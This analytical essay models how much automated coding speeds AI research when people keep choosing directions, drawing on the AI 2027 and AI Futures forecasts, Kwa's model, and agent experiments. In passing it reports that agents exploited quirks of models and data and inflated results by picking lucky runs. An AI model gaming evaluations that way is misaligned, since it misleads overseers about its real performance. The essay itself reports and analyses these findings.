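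With AI doing much of the work, the median gap in AI 2027's simulation shrinks to about 0.3 years, with a 90th percentile of 0.95 years. Four professional forecasters from the firm FutureSearch gave a median of 0.55 years and a range from 0 to 2.1 years.

The simulation raises the multiplier from 5 to 25 as the AI approaches the second milestone. If the multiplier rises by a constant percentage with each month's worth of human-only work completed, four years of such work take about 0.4 calendar years. Including the 15% chance of no gap brings the median close to 0.3.

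| Progress multiplier during the gap | Calendar time for 4 years of human-only work |
|---|---|
| Rises from 5 to 25 | 0.4 years |
| Stays at 5 | 0.8 years |
| Rises from 1.5 to 25 | 0.9 years |
| Stays at 2.5 | 1.6 years |
| Stays at 1.5 | 2.7 years |

The multiplier's rise from 5 to 25 matters about as much as its starting value. That rise requires the laboratory to hand over more of its research decisions as the AI's taste improves. If people kept making all of them, the multiplier would stay much closer to 5, and the gap would last at least twice as long. The forecast of 0.3 years therefore applies to a laboratory where people are already giving up control of research directions.

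AI 2027 uses the same approach to forecast the progress from the researcher to superintelligence. According to *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, the median human-only times for all the stages after the coder add up to well over a century, which the forecast compresses into about a year. Nearly all of that compression comes from the multipliers, so an error in them matters far more than it would in a forecast of ordinary progress.

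The human-only times are at least as uncertain as the multipliers. Lifland told AXRP that they were the method's biggest weakness, because it is hard to know even how to ask the question. Some of the estimates came from Kokotajlo's ideas about what each step would require, and Lifland extrapolated from these to later milestones. Nobody can check the estimates against experience, because no laboratory has had a superhuman coder and continued its research without using it.

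### What the forecasters have changed

The takeoff forecast assumes that the superhuman coder appears in March 2027, as it does in AI 2027. Lifland's own median for that milestone was 2030 when he published the companion forecast with Jurkovic. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, AI Futures Project, the organisation behind the scenario, objects to news articles that implied its members had been confident about 2027.

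The companion forecast contained two errors. It assumed that if AI permanently doubled the speed of research, software efficiency would also permanently grow twice as fast, even though improvements get harder to find. It also overstated how much AI systems would help before reaching the level of a superhuman coder. Lifland and Jurkovic give an example in which the multiplier rises from 1.1 to 8.5. At the halfway point it should have been 1.87, but a bug in the code made it 3.06. They estimate that the bug moved the median arrival of the superhuman coder by about nine months.

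Neither error affects the derivation of the fivefold speedup. Lifland told AXRP that the takeoff forecast could simply divide human-only time by the multiplier, because both refer to research at the same stage, when people and AI face equally hard problems.

In December 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland added a notice to the takeoff forecast saying that it relies substantially on intuitive judgement and is highly uncertain. They considered this unavoidable because there is too little evidence to extrapolate from. On 31 December they pointed readers to a replacement, described in AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). The new model's main coding milestone, the Automated Coder, only has to replace a company's human coders at their ordinary speed and number, so its multiplier is not directly comparable with the superhuman coder's multiplier of 5.

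## What do the forecasting models built since then give?

The AI Futures Model calculates how much faster a laboratory with automated coding would go, rather than starting from a guess. It derives the speedup from the amount of coding labour, the supply of experiment compute and the quality of research decisions, and updates it as AI improves. Data support some of the inputs, and AI Futures Project calls the rest intuitive guesses. Thomas Kwa of METR has since built a much simpler model of the same process. We can use either model to work out how much automated coding would speed up research if people kept choosing the directions.

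### From coding labour to software progress

The AI Futures Model divides coding into many tasks, some easier for AI than others. The share of tasks AI can do rises along an S-shaped (logistic) curve as effective compute grows. The labour on each task is the sum of the human and AI labour assigned to it, and the model assigns people wherever they add the most. It combines the tasks with an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 1/3, so too little labour on some tasks holds back coding as a whole.

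Let *G* be the total coding labour as a multiple of what people supply on their own. To allow for diminishing returns to parallel work, the model counts only the square root of *G*. A hundred times the coding labour is worth as much as coders who are ten times as fast. The model then combines coding with experiment compute, *K*, using the same kind of formula as the two-input model of labour and chips:

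*X* = (*β* (*G*^0.5)^*r* + (1 − *β*) (*K*^0.65)^*r*)^(1/*r*)

*X* is experiment throughput, the rate at which the laboratory completes experiments. The exponent *r* is about −0.155, which corresponds to a σ of 0.87 between coding and compute. The weight *β* now measures how much coding alone matters, rather than all research labour.

Throughput multiplied by research taste, *T*, gives research effort. A median researcher has a taste of 1, and the December 2025 version gave the best researchers 3.7. Software efficiency, *S*, then grows at the rate

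growth of *S* = *T* × *X* / *S*^*d*.

The exponent *d* describes how quickly improvements get harder to find. If *d* were 0.5, a laboratory that had made its software four times as efficient would need twice the research effort to keep improving it at the same percentage rate.

In these formulas, the choice of directions affects only *T*. When people make all the research decisions, *T* stays at its human level, and automated coding can speed up progress only by raising *X*.

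### What an Automated Coder is worth

AI Futures Project defines an Automated Coder as an AI that could replace all the human coders at a present-day company while using at most 5% of the company's computing power. The company would progress as fast as it would with human coders and no AI. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes the milestone more simply as the point at which the company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

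In the median case, coding uplift at this milestone is 32-fold, according to the AI Futures Project update of August 2026, even though the AI only has to match the staff it replaces. The uplift can be this large because the company still has its engineers when it reaches the milestone. Suppose AI is far faster than people at 97% of coding tasks and weak at the other 3%. If every engineer moves to that 3%, those tasks get about 33 times as much human labour as before.

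Turning coding uplift into a progress multiplier requires a value for *β*. The forecasters set it by estimating how fast research would go with unlimited coding labour and today's chips. Their 90% interval runs from 2 to 201 times the current pace, so their estimate is very uncertain. The middle of this range on a logarithmic scale is 20, which implies a *β* of about 0.37. The table applies the throughput formula and holds compute and research taste fixed.

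| Coding labour, compared with people alone | If the limit is 2 | If the limit is 20 | If the limit is 201 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 times | 1.2 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 100 times | 1.2 | 2.1 | 3.3 |
| 1,000 times | 1.3 | 2.9 | 5.5 |

So a 32-fold coding uplift makes software progress about 1.8 times as fast. If the entire uplift came from faster coders, with no losses from working in parallel, progress would be about 3 times as fast.

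The superhuman coder in AI 2027 is a stronger system, equivalent to having 30 times as many coding staff working 30 times as fast, or 900 copies of the staff. The same formula gives it a multiplier of 2.9, or 4.3 if the square root applies only to the increase in numbers. Part of the difference from AI 2027's fivefold figure therefore comes from the weaker milestone.

The formula has no term for the hours people spend analysing results and planning, so under it ten times as many experiments need no more human thought. This makes 1.8 too high for a laboratory whose researchers are already busy. The formula also assumes that experiments will need as much compute as they do now. Kwa points out that a very capable AI might learn to run them with less, and the original fivefold estimate consisted mostly of gains of this kind. These two simplifications bias the estimate in opposite directions,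 and a multiplier somewhat below 2 is still a reasonable reading of the model for coding alone.

For comparison, Davidson and Houlden consider AI that automates all of AI research. They assume that deploying it would initially speed up software progress by a factor of 2 to 32, with a median of 8.

### From coder to researcher

The model's second stage runs from the Automated Coder to the superhuman AI researcher, whose definition is again weaker than in AI 2027. The AI must qualify as an Automated Coder and, using up to 1% of the company's computing power, match the research taste of a staff whose members are all as skilled as the company's best researcher. It doesn't have to be 30 times as fast or as numerous.

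The length of this stage depends on how much automated coding speeds up research, how good the AI's taste is when the stage begins, and how quickly that taste improves. In the model, the AI replaces every researcher whose taste is worse than its own. The company's overall taste is the average taste of whoever remains, so it rises slowly at first and much faster once the AI has overtaken most of the staff.

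In this model, the period when AI does all the coding and people choose all the directions may be short. In December 2025, Kokotajlo's median forecast for the arrival of the Automated Coder was late 2029. He noted that under his default settings, AI would match the research taste of a company's median researcher around May 2030. A company could still have people choose the directions after that, but it would make slower progress.

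In the final stage, AI does all of the research. According to AI Futures Project, further gains in coding then matter less and less, because the lab runs short of compute for experiments. The fastest simulations depend on taste improving quickly enough that each doubling of research speed takes less time than the one before. With Lifland's median settings, improvements in taste alone aren't enough, and each doubling takes 20% longer than the last. Successive doublings get faster in 38% of his simulations.

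### Why the forecasters moved their dates back

The model that accompanied AI 2027 put the superhuman coder in January 2027 when Lifland set every input to its median. The AI Futures Model put it in December 2031. AI Futures Project divides the five-year delay roughly as follows:

| Change | Delay |
|---|---|
| Less speedup from AI before the superhuman coder | 2 years |
| New estimates of inputs, mostly for the trend in AI's coding ability | 1 year |
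| Slower projected growth in computing power and staff | 1 year |
| Experiment compute included as an input to research | 1 year |

The two years in the first row come from correcting the old forecast, which neglected diminishing returns and overestimated early help from AI. The bug caused half of that overestimate. The other half came from the forecasters' deliberate assumption that AI halfway to the superhuman coder, measured in orders of magnitude of effective compute, would provide half of the final speedup on a logarithmic scale. In the new model, the intermediate speedup follows from the formulas and is lower.

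An example shows why it is so low. Suppose AI does half of all coding tasks instantly and none of the rest. With a σ of 1/3, coding labour becomes 2.8 times as productive. Taking the square root reduces that to 1.7, and combining it with a fixed supply of chips reduces it to 1.2, so the laboratory's software progress is only about 20% faster. With Lifland's median settings, AI was making software research just 1.1 times as fast in December 2025.

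These corrections changed the group's views more than any new evidence about AI did. A change of method can move the dates by five years, so both the dates and the multipliers they depend on are rough estimates.

### Dating the Automated Coder from coding uplift

The first version of the model used METR's time horizon to estimate when the Automated Coder would arrive. The time horizon is the length of coding task that AI can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a person. The forecasters extended the trend in time horizons until it reached a length they judged sufficient to replace the coding staff. Lifland's settings gave a median of late 2030. To allow for mistakes in the model and shortages of training data, he moved his own forecast to mid-2032, with an 80% range from mid-2027 to 2085.

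By April 2026, AI Futures Project had moved Kokotajlo's median from late 2029 to mid-2028. Lifland's median moved to mid-2030, according to AI Productivity's *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026). The *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* lists a switch to a newer version of METR's measurements as one reason for the changes.

The August update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), reports slightly shorter dates again, but the method changed more than the dates. The forecasters now give the most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at leading companies. Kokotajlo had already written in December that he would prefer to extrapolate uplift if good data existed. Estimating the uplift an Automated Coder would provide is easier than estimating whether it needs a time horizon of a month or a century.

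The simple version of the method needs only three numbers. An uplift of 1 means AI provides no help, so the forecasters subtract 1 and assume that the remainder doubles at regular intervals. Let *u* be the uplift today, *U* the uplift at the Automated Coder and *D* the doubling time. Then

time remaining = *D* × log₂((*U* − 1)/(*u* − 1)).

Kokotajlo's median estimates are an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of 5 months and an uplift of 20 at the milestone. The uplift minus 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from August 2026 puts the milestone in May 2028. The table shows how the date changes with the inputs.

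| Uplift today | Doubling time | Uplift at the Automated Coder | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 20 | May 2028 |
| 2 | 5 months | 32 | September 2028 |
| 2 | 3.5 months | 20 | November 2027 |
| 1.2 | 5 months | 20 | May 2029 |
| 4 | 5 months | 20 | September 2027 |

The forecast assumes that growth stays exponential, so even a large error about today's uplift moves the date by only about a year. The result depends mostly on that assumption, and the evidence for the doubling time is thin. It comes mainly from two surveys of Anthropic employees, whose reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. Taken literally, that means uplift minus 1 doubled every two months. AI Futures Project lengthens this to about 3.5 months because the model in the later survey was ahead of Anthropic's long-run trend.

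Kokotajlo argues that if employees always exaggerate by the same factor, their answers would still give the right doubling time. But the earlier survey's figure is a median among heavy users of Anthropic's coding tool, whereas the later survey's is a geometric mean, which a few very high answers can raise. He settled on a doubling time of 5 months partly out of respect for researchers who think growth has been slower.

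The full model uses today's uplift and its doubling time to set how quickly AI takes over coding tasks, then calculates when the AI qualifies as an Automated Coder. The forecasters also run it with time horizons or company revenue in place of uplift. All three versions give similar dates, which makes Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. However, the same people chose the inputs for all three. They tried not to look at the results while choosing, but acknowledge they may have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views. Lifland had also seen the simple model's results before he set his uplift inputs.

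Another forecaster on the team, Brendan Halstead, thought the model was too confident. It gave him a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030, which he lowered to 60%. All the August forecasts assume companies go as fast as the technology allows, so a pause or a government limit would make the dates later.

### Kwa's eight parameters

The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* presents a version with eight, intended to be easier to understand. Kwa wrote it in about 15 hours and describes the parameter values as educated guesses.

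In this model, *f* is the share of all AI research work that AI can do, with choosing directions included in the total. Automated tasks never hold anything up, so people spend all their time on the remaining share, 1 − *f*. If *L* is human labour and *C* is computing power, research output is

(*L*/(1 − *f*))^*α* × *C*^*ζ*.

The factor 1/(1 − *f*) is the maximum speedup under Amdahl's law. It doubles effective labour when AI can do half of the work and multiplies it by ten when AI can do 90%. The exponent *α* plays the same role as labour's exponent in the Cobb-Douglas model of labour and chips.

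Kwa puts labour's weight, *α*/(*α* + *ζ*), between 0.12 and 0.35, and *α* + *ζ* between 0.8 and 1. If the sum is 1 and labour's weight is 0.25, *α* is 0.25. An *f* of 0.5 then multiplies output by 2^0.25, or about 1.2, and an *f* of 0.9 multiplies it by 10^0.25, or about 1.8. The other columns use values of *α* near the ends of Kwa's range.

| Share of research automated | Gain in labour | Output if *α* = 0.1 | Output if *α* = 0.25 | Output if *α* = 0.35 |
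|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| 60% | 2.5 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| 90% | 10 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| 99% | 100 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 5.0 |

When people still choose all the directions, *f* can't exceed the share of the work that was originally implementation. If that share is 50% to 60%, Kwa's formula gives a multiplier between 1.1 and 1.4. AI would also have to take over most of the thinking to reach the lower rows.

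Kwa's model links *f* to effective compute through another logistic curve. He estimates that AI could do between a quarter and half of the work in January 2026. He assumes that raising the share from 50% to 73% takes between 4.5 and 67 times as much effective compute. The median date for 99% automation is late 2032 in the METR note's summary and mid-2032 in its observations.

The note also predicts that research output will be 300 to 3,000 times as high by 2035. Most of that increase comes from growth in computing power, which the progress multiplier excludes. With a *ζ* of 0.75, the assumed growth in chips alone multiplies output by roughly 200. Automating between 99% and 99.9% of the work multiplies it by only 3 to 6.

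Kwa concludes that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it down. In his own model, a later date requires both slow automation and steeply diminishing returns. Kwa is more confident than the evidence supports, because there is almost no data to check his model's central assumption about how the share of automated work grows as AI improves. He would like to test the model on data from before 2026, but considers this infeasible because AI automated so little research before 2025.

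### Where the two models disagree

Kwa made most of his simplifications deliberately cautious, so that they would delay automation.

| | AI Futures Model | Kwa's model |
|---|---|---|
| Substitution between tasks | σ = 1/3, between coding tasks | σ = 0, between all research tasks |
| Automated tasks | Somewhat faster than people at first, then improve | Never hold up the work |
| Highest level of automation | All coding | Approaches 100% but never reaches it |
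| Substitution between labour and compute | σ of about 0.87 | σ = 1 |
| Research taste | A separate factor | Not modelled separately |

Kwa's main criticism of the original model was that it depended on time horizons. One input describes whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last, and changing it could move the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. The forecasters replied that they use time horizons only to find the level of effective compute at which the milestone occurs, and that other measures could be used instead. Their August update used one, largely accepting Kwa's view that more direct measures, such as uplift, would give tighter estimates.

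They also disagree about whether σ for labour and compute should be exactly 1. Kwa says Lifland rejected this value because it implies that infinite compute would produce infinite progress, even with a fixed staff. Kwa finds this less absurd than it sounds, since developers with unlimited compute might reach superintelligence within weeks. He also says the ratio of labour to compute changes too little in his forecasts for the choice to matter much.

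Research taste is a more serious point of disagreement. Kwa suspects that coding and taste may be two ends of a single range of skills, from small tasks to large ones. Early taste would then be much like the planning that coding already involves. If he is right, AI that can do all the coding would already make many of the smaller research decisions, and a model that treats the two skills as separate would overstate the gap between the milestones.

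He also questions how the AI Futures Model averages taste across a company. In that average, the best 0.3% of researchers, each with 3.7 times the median taste, contribute only about 1% of the total. But they may set directions for everyone else, so their taste would affect far more experiments than their own. The forecasters agreed that a plain average was too simple and said they had run out of time to replace it. They also said the model doesn't capture how people and AI might make better decisions together than either would alone. That omission is significant for a laboratory where people stay in charge, since its researchers would presumably ask the AI for advice.

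### Forecasters on a threefold acceleration

Before either model existed, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 18 people about faster AI progress in a 2025 pilot. Eight were experts in forecasting AI, and ten were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions on general questions. Participants estimated the probability that, at some point before 2029, effective compute would grow as much in two years as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024.

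If software and computing power each account for half of AI progress, a threefold acceleration in overall progress corresponds to a software multiplier of 5, which is AI 2027's figure for the superhuman coder. The participants thought physical computing power was unlikely to accelerate much, so most of the speedup would have to come from software.

The median expert gave a threefold acceleration a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster gave it 8%. When asked to suppose that AI did better than human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the superforecasters raised their estimate to 18%, while the experts raised theirs only to 20.5%. Results on day-long research tasks made little difference to either group's estimates, because many participants already expected AI to master those tasks by 2027. The experts put the chance of the acceleration above 50% only if a panel agreed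 that AI could replace human researchers, and some superforecasters doubted the acceleration even then.

A two-year period that ends before 2029 must begin before 2027, so some of these low probabilities reflect the deadline rather than doubt about the eventual speedup. The sample is also tiny, only one of the experts had a doctorate in computer science, and answers to several questions differed by orders of magnitude. Still, most participants didn't expect a threefold acceleration before 2029 even from an AI that completes month-long open-ended projects, which involve much more than writing code.

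### Counting from the Automated Coder

Some policy research now uses the Automated Coder as its starting point. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, asks whether a regulator could limit both the monthly risk of an AI catastrophe and the length of the delay to development. The paper's model runs from the Automated Coder to the point when AI outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Without regulation, this period lasts 18 months, a figure taken from AI Futures Project.

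Over those 18 months, compute grows eightfold. Research speed rises with the square root of compute, so this growth makes research 2.8 times as fast. Better AI multiplies the speed by another ten for the same compute. By the end, research is about 28 times as fast as it was when the Automated Coder arrived. Gan bases the scenario on AI Futures Project's judgements and doesn't estimate these numbers independently.

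The paper doesn't consider a laboratory where AI contributes only code, but its equations can be used to calculate how long one would take. If research stayed as productive per unit of compute as it was at the Automated Coder, the same progress would take 30 months. The tenfold gain saves only a year because most of it comes late and growing compute drives much of the progress in either case. A laboratory where people kept choosing the directions would lose some of that gain, so it would take between 18 and 30 months.

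## How much does the choice of directions matter once experiments are cheap to code?

Automating implementation lets a laboratory run more experiments, but how much it learns from each one still depends on research taste, which changes little if the same people keep setting the directions. How much this limits the laboratory's progress depends on how widely taste varies and how well extra experiments can substitute for better taste.

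### How much better the best researchers are

The forecasts take their numbers for research taste largely from one small survey. Between November 2024 and March 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland asked eight friends who worked, or had worked, at OpenAI or Google DeepMind to compare two imaginary versions of their company, one where everyone was as good as its best people and one where everyone was as good as its median. They had guessed beforehand that the first would make progress 4 times as fast. The median answer was 6.25, with better selection of experiments alone accounting for a factor of 3.25. If the factors multiply, everything else accounted for about 1.9, so the respondents thought good researchers' advantage came more from choosing experiments than from engineering.

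A real company already employs some of its best people, so Kokotajlo and Lifland counted the gain from upgrading the whole staff as only the square root of 6.25, or 2.5. The same adjustment turns 3.25 into 1.8. On these figures, giving everyone the taste of the best researcher would speed up progress about as much as automating all the coding, and would need no extra chips.

The forecasters reused the 3.25 for a later stage of AI 2027, squaring it to get roughly 10, which raised the progress multiplier from 25 to 250. The AI Futures Model gives the best researchers a similar advantage, 3.7 times the median, but the same forecasters helped build both models, so the agreement adds little evidence.

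The answers are weak evidence because they come from eight friends imagining a company that has never existed. The friends may also have confused taste with other advantages. A researcher with a good reputation gets more chips and stronger colleagues, and so has more successes for others to remember. Kokotajlo and Lifland also cite the very high pay of top researchers. That pay is consistent with a large gap in ability, but companies also pay for knowledge of what their rivals are doing.

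The two forecasters go much further and guess that AI could eventually choose experiments at least 1,000 times as well as the best people. They see no sign of a plateau at the top of the human range, and they think human minds cover a tiny part of what is possible. They call this reasoning highly speculative. If it is right, keeping people in charge of directions would hold back research more and more as AI improved, but we can't learn that from a survey about human colleagues.

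### Can many tries replace good choices?

Suppose the values of research ideas follow a lognormal distribution, meaning their logarithms form a bell curve. Most ideas are then worth little and a few are worth a lot. If the median idea has a value of 1 and the standard deviation of the natural logarithms is 1, about one idea in six is worth more than 2.7, and one in 44 is worth more than 7.4.

A laboratory tests *n* rival ideas for the same part of its system, such as *n* variants of sparse attention, and keeps the best. If *F*(*v*) is the chance that one idea is worth less than *v*, the chance that all of them are is *F*(*v*)^*n*. Setting this to one half gives the median value of the winner:

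best of *n* = exp(Φ⁻¹(0.5^(1/*n*))).

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. For ten ideas, 0.5^(1/10) is 0.933, which corresponds to 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the best idea is worth e^1.5, or about 4.5. The table compares a researcher of median taste with one whose ideas are all 3.25 times as valuable.

| Ideas tested | Winner with median taste | Winner with 3.25 times the taste | Tests the median researcher needs to match it |
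|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3.3 | 5 or 6 |
| 10 | 4.5 | 14.5 | about 190 |
| 100 | 11.7 | 38 | about 5,100 |
| 1,000 | 24 | 80 | about 115,000 |

Testing ten ideas instead of one makes the best idea found 4.5 times as valuable, but going from 100 to 1,000 only doubles its value. Extra tests also become a worse substitute for taste as the number of tests grows. The median researcher needs five or six tests to match one idea from a colleague with better taste, but matching the best of that colleague's 100 ideas takes 51 times as many tests as the colleague ran.

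The value of the best idea depends heavily on how much the ideas vary in value. Halving the standard deviation makes the best of 100 ideas worth 3.4, and doubling it makes the best worth 138. Automating implementation therefore helps most in areas where nearly every idea fails but a rare success is enormous.

The calculation also assumes that the laboratory can use only one successful idea. But a cleaner dataset and a faster program can both go into the same model. If all improvements combined like this, ten times as many tests would produce roughly ten times the gain until good ideas ran short. Anthropic argues that ideas like the Transformer arrive years apart and that most progress in AI is incremental, with researchers scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. To the extent that this is true, the number of experiments matters more than the table suggests, though someone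 still has to decide which problems get computing time.

In 2024, Lifland built an early model of research that treats taste as the number of experiments a team considers before choosing one to run. *Pseudocode for the model*, an unfinished draft, starts with a pool of 10,000 experiments. Each experiment's design, programming, running and analysis times, and its effect on algorithmic efficiency, are drawn at random from lognormal distributions. Ten teams work through the pool, each running up to three experiments at once. A team with taste *T* looks at *T* random experiments and starts the one expected to yield the most improvement per unit of the team's working time.

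If experiments differed only in value, a 3.25-fold advantage in taste would correspond to a *T* of five or six. The team with better taste would run one experiment where another team would have to run five or six to find something equally good, so it would need fewer chips as well as less time.

Under Lifland's selection rule, faster coding can also lead people to choose better experiments, even if their taste stays the same. Suppose one experiment would improve efficiency by 4% and take ten weeks of work, eight of them coding. Another would improve it by 1% and take two weeks, one of them coding. The team picks the smaller one, which gives 0.5% per week against 0.4%. When coding takes no time, the larger one gives 2% per week against 1%, so the team switches. Kokotajlo and Lifland say they never found time to explore this model in detail, so its rules are more useful than any number it might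 produce.

### When tests use chips and small tests mislead

So far, this section has ignored the computing power needed for testing. *AI Research Preference Models* (2026) considers an agent that can propose far more candidates than it has the computing power to run. The paper calls the choice of which candidates to run the main lever on research progress, and proposes a separate model to make that choice. If a laboratory has chips for 100 full-sized tests, automating the coding still leaves it with 100 tests, so only better candidates can push the winner above 11.7.

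The laboratory could run smaller tests instead, if their results predict an idea's value at full size. Suppose the correlation between the two is 0.5, with both measured as logarithms. If the laboratory runs 1,000 small tests and adopts the idea that does best, that idea is typically worth about 4.9 at full size, roughly the same as the best idea from a dozen full-sized tests. If a small test takes a thousandth of the computing power of a full-sized one, all 1,000 together use only as much as one full-sized test. If it takes a tenth, they use as much as 100 full-sized tests, which would typically have found an idea more than twice as good.

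An Anthropic experiment shows how poorly small-scale results can transfer to larger models. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* describes nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 working on an AI safety problem, how a weak model can train a stronger one without holding it back. Two human researchers recovered 23% of the performance that the strong model loses by learning from a weak teacher. The agents, given five more days, recovered 97%. These experiments used models with 0.5 and 4 billion parameters. When Anthropic applied the best method to Claude Sonnet 4, one of its commercial models, the gain was half a point, which was not statistically significant.

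The method may not have failed completely on the larger model, since Anthropic tried only one simple way of evaluating it there. But Anthropic also found that the agents tended to exploit quirks of the models and data they worked with. Results varied even between small-scale tasks, with the best method recovering 94% in mathematics and 47% in code. More tries would have raised the score without showing which methods would still work at a different scale, and judging that is part of research taste.

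In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, contestants try to train a small language model to a fixed quality as quickly as possible. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), two coding agents spent two weeks on a version in which they could change little besides the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts a model during training. They made about 10,000 runs, used about 14,000 chip-hours and reduced the number of training steps by 2%, from 2,990 to 2,930.

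Better agents have since gone further. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* compares 18 models over 153 autonomous runs. Claude Fable 5 got down to 2,726 steps, and the next best model reached 2,920. The runs differed in length and in the software around the model, but the gap suggests that an agent's choice of experiments matters at least as much as the number it runs, and that some of the skill in choosing them improves from one model to the next.

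### Picking the low apples

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, explain why agents might improve an algorithm quickly and then stall. Possible improvements are apples on a tree. A person can reach all of them, while a robot works faster for the same money but reaches only the lower branches. If λ is the share of apples within the robot's reach,

apples remaining = λ e^(−*r*ₕ*x*ₕ − *r*ₐ*x*ₐ) + (1 − λ) e^(−*r*ₕ*x*ₕ).

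Here *x*ₕ and *x*ₐ are the money spent on people and on agents, and *r*ₕ and *r*ₐ are the rates at which they find unpicked apples. The first term counts the low apples, which both can pick, and the second counts the high ones, which only people can reach.

Suppose, for example, that half of the apples are low and that agents find them ten times as fast as people do for the same spending (*r*ₐ = 1 and *r*ₕ = 0.1).

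| Units of money spent | Picked by agents alone | Picked by people alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32% | 10% |
| 5 | 50% | 39% |
| 10 | 50% | 63% |
| 20 | 50% | 86% |

The laboratory does best if it spends its first 2.2 units of money on agents and the rest on people. The agents pick 44% of the apples, which would have cost 5.9 units with people alone. The laboratory saves this 3.7 units only once, because afterwards people pick the same percentage of the remaining apples per unit of money as they would have without agents.

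Most models of AI research assume that AI multiplies the pace for as long as people use it. Cunningham and Shetty instead predict a jump, then a return to the human pace until a more capable AI model produces another jump. Running the same agent twice as long doesn't double the gain. They estimate that agents in March 2026 could advance a well-optimised algorithm by about a week of professional work, though elsewhere in the same note they say about a month. Companies release models and improve the software around them so often that the jumps may look like steady acceleration from outside.

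A later measurement on the NanoGPT speedrun fits the pattern. From interviews with two frequent contributors, METR (2026) estimated that people need about 16 hours, or $2,400, for each 1% improvement. It then ran agents on the same code and looked for the budget above which people would achieve more than the agents for the same money. That budget was between zero and $3,000, depending on the model. At METR's rounded price of $2,500 per 1%, even $3,000 buys only a 1.2% improvement. The apparent gains from two older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, disappeared when METR retested them, because the agents had been picking lucky runs. Experiments made up 70–90% of the cost of most runs, so most of the cost would have remained even if thinking and coding had been free.

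The improvements differ in kind as well as size. Human contributors to the speedrun invented Muon, an optimizer that cut training time by 21% and that several developers of large models have since adopted. Cunningham and Shetty describe two patches contributed with AI help that saved about 1% each, one by calling a faster library and the other by merging two operations. In a similar project by the researcher Andrej Karpathy, an agent tried about 700 changes in two days and found about 20 that together produced an 11% gain. Karpathy had not found these changes himself, but he didn't consider them groundbreaking.

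Some parts of AI development have more easy improvements available than others. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as making a finished model run faster, and less with new architectures. Progress could therefore speed up for a while, then slow when the parts that AI helps less with become the bottleneck, as Amdahl's law would predict.

The apple-picking model covers agents that search alone, so it leaves out the supply of chips and the help agents give to people. It also excludes the possibility that a human discovery puts new apples within an agent's reach, which matters when people set the directions. Once somebody has invented a new optimizer, agents can quickly tune its settings and write fast code for it. A good human choice is then worth more than it used to be, and the laboratory gets a jump after each discovery as well as a larger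 one after each new model.

### How many projects can one person direct?

Suppose a researcher has 25 hours a week for research decisions. She spends one hour choosing and specifying each experiment and four hours interpreting it, so she can direct five a week. If agents prepare the results so well that interpretation takes one hour, she can direct 12. Faster coding would not raise that number further, because her hours are already full.

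Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) gives some idea of how people and agents share decisions now, based on about 400,000 sessions with the company's coding tool. On average, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of the decisions about how to do it. Claude took about eight actions for each instruction where people kept most of the decisions about method, and about 16 where Claude made most of the planning decisions. People can get more work out of each instruction by giving up some of the planning, but in the laboratory in question they keep it.

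Knowing the subject helps too. An instruction from an expert led to 12 actions and 3,200 words of output, compared with five actions and 600 words for a novice. Sessions with novices reached verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28–33% for people of intermediate skill or better. Deep expertise added little beyond basic competence.

This finding is compatible with the survey in which the best researchers were worth several median ones, because a session counts as a success if it does what the person wanted, even if the person wanted something pointless. The users were also a broad mix of professions, and Claude rated both their expertise and their success.

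Anthropic says that working with capable models has produced far more new ideas, tools and initiatives than the company can pursue. Its staff already seem to be limited by their attention, so ranking ideas becomes a larger part of their job.

Faster feedback might make people better at ranking research directions. A researcher who gets a result in a day, while she still remembers why she expected something else, can correct her judgement more often than one who waits six weeks. But the most instructive result is often whether an idea works in a large model, and finding that out still takes as long as the training run. Any improvement in judgement would therefore probably be slow, and it could be offset if people lose understanding when they no longer write the code, as two of Owen's interviewees feared.

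### Claude's research decisions compared with people's

Anthropic has tested whether its models can make some of these choices. It reviewed sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. It picked 129 moments when the researcher took an unhelpful direction before getting back on track. Claude models proposed a next step based only on the work up to that point. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model's next step or the researcher's was better. Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025, won 51% of the comparisons. Claude Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

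Anthropic chose moments when the researchers had gone wrong, so these percentages don't mean that Claude has better judgement than the researchers. At another 127 moments, when the researcher's next move was already strong, the models made the better choice only about 20% of the time. If both rates held generally, over two-thirds of researchers' decisions would have to be of the weaker kind for Claude to make the better choice more than half the time.

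The rise from 51% to 64% is more informative than either figure alone because both models were tested on the same moments. But with 129 cases, each percentage has a margin of error of about eight points, and a Claude judge may favour suggestions that resemble its own. The decisions were also small. Picking the next step in an investigation is easier than deciding whether the investigation is worth a month of a team's time.

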